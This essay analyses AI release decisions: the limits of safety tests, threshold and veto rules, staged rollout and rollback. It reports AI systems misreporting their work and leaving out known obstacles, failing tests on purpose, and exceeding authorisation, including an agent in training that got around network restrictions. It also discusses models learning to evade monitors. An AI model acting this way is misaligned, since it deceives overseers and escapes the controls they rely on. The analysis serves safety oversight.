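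*Misalignment classifiers* points out that one agent may fail a test of dangerous skills by mistake and another on purpose, and the transcripts of their work could look the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", which appears to cover the model's tendency to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Such an omission could be careless or deliberate. If the developer tries to fix it, a careless model might learn to report more fully, but a model that hides obstacles deliberately might learn to hide them better.

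Some behaviour can never be tested safely. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would take control of the company's computers if it had a real chance of succeeding. Giving it that chance would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. The developer has to infer the answer from how the model behaves in safer situations, and nobody yet knows how reliable that inference is.

Several replies are possible, but none is complete. Developers can stage fake opportunities, but the model may recognise them. They can try to read a model's motives from its internal workings, but current methods are not good enough to settle the question. They can also train models with known bad motives and study how those motives affect behaviour in new situations. People have the same difficulty judging one another, and society copes partly because few individuals can do irreparable damage. Developers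 can similarly limit what a model can reach, which does not require guessing its motives.

### Rules for deciding on a release

Even with good safety tests, the developer needs a rule for combining their results with the reward. The simplest is a weighted sum. Suppose candidate A scores 70 for user approval and 95 for safety, and candidate B scores 78 and 90. With equal weights, B wins by 168 to 165 despite its lower safety score. The choice may depend on weights that somebody set for convenience.

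Setting a minimum safety score and then choosing on reward limits this trade. With a threshold of 93, only A could be released. But reward still decides among the candidates that pass. Suppose, as before, that 10 of the 20 candidates are safe and the test passes 95% of safe ones and 20% of unsafe ones. If reward is unrelated to safety, the developer releases an unsafe candidate about 16% of the time. If the unsafe candidates score one standard deviation higher on reward, as a flattering model might, this rises to about 46%. Without the test it would be 89%, so the threshold is well worth having, but it protects much less than the test's error rates suggest.

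Running a second test only on the winner restores much of the protection. If the second test is as good as the first and its misses are independent of the first test's, the chance that a winner which passes both is unsafe falls from 46% to about 15%. If the winner fails, the developer should keep the current model in service until the next round, because testing the runners-up in turn would make the second test another selection step.

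People outside the product team can also hold a veto. They can object to faults that no test covers, and they have less to gain from a launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let such objections block a release. But vetoes can also block safe models. If 20 independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of safe candidates, only 36% of safe candidates pass them all, and the team will be tempted to waive a check, as Agaram's developers did. Developers should therefore decide in advance who may waive a check and what happens if no candidate passes.

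### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's rules have become stricter since 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The system card also covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, exploits a planted opportunity to cheat, and is honest about a broken search tool. It also covers outside evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI amended the card to clarify which evaluations it had built after training, and to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Both changes help readers, since a test that existed during training may have influenced that training.

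Later that month, OpenAI vetoed the release of a finished model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

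Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task becomes difficult. This improvement may well be connected to the fault, as the two seem to have been in OpenAI's earlier long-running model. In a weighted sum, the model's persistence could have outweighed the fault and led to its release.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The accounts of GPT-6.1 give no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the new model was clearly better or OpenAI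 lowered its standard.

They also don't explain whether OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 from scratch or revised the model that had failed. If it revised the failed model using the same tests as a guide, passing them the second time is weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI did adjust the model's refusals after tests showed that it had become easier to persuade the model to ignore its safety training. This was an ordinary and reasonable fix, but it makes those tests less informative about the resulting model. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since evaluations grow more misleading as models become more capable. The increase in test awareness supports that view, though it doesn't show how much the scores overstate safety.

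### What rollback can and cannot undo

Some faults will get through any release rule, so developers also release models in stages, monitor them, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Staging limits how many people a fault can reach. Suppose the earlier service, which answers a billion queries a day, has a fault that does serious harm in one reply in 100 million. A full release that lasts five days, about as long as the GPT-4o update did, would produce about 50 harmful replies. A five-day stage with 1% of users would produce 0.5 on average. But it would have a 61% chance of producing none, and the developer would then probably go on to the full release.

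The choice of early users can also affect which problems are found before launch. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model before launch and give feedback. Volunteers would probably notice changes in tone and ability, but they may include few of the isolated or distressed people whom a flattering model could harm most.

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it quickly. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent OpenAI was training, which was supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. (The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.) The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 more actions in that time. By November, Bloomberg reports, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable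 models with their internet access cut off, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts.

Rollback changes only what a model does from then on, and only for users the developer still serves. It can't recall messages an agent has sent or data it has published, or undo harm users have already suffered. If other developers have already trained on the faulty model's output, the fault may survive in their models. Rollback therefore protects well against harm that appears quickly and ends once the model is withdrawn, but poorly against delayed harm.

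Monitoring after release is the last test a model faces, and a developer can spoil it in the same way as the others. The developer may be tempted to train the next model on the transcripts that a monitor flags. This may well remove the fault, but it may also teach the model to do the same thing in a form the monitor misses. A developer could use the alerts from some monitors for training and keep at least one other whose alerts go only to the people who decide whether to roll the model back.
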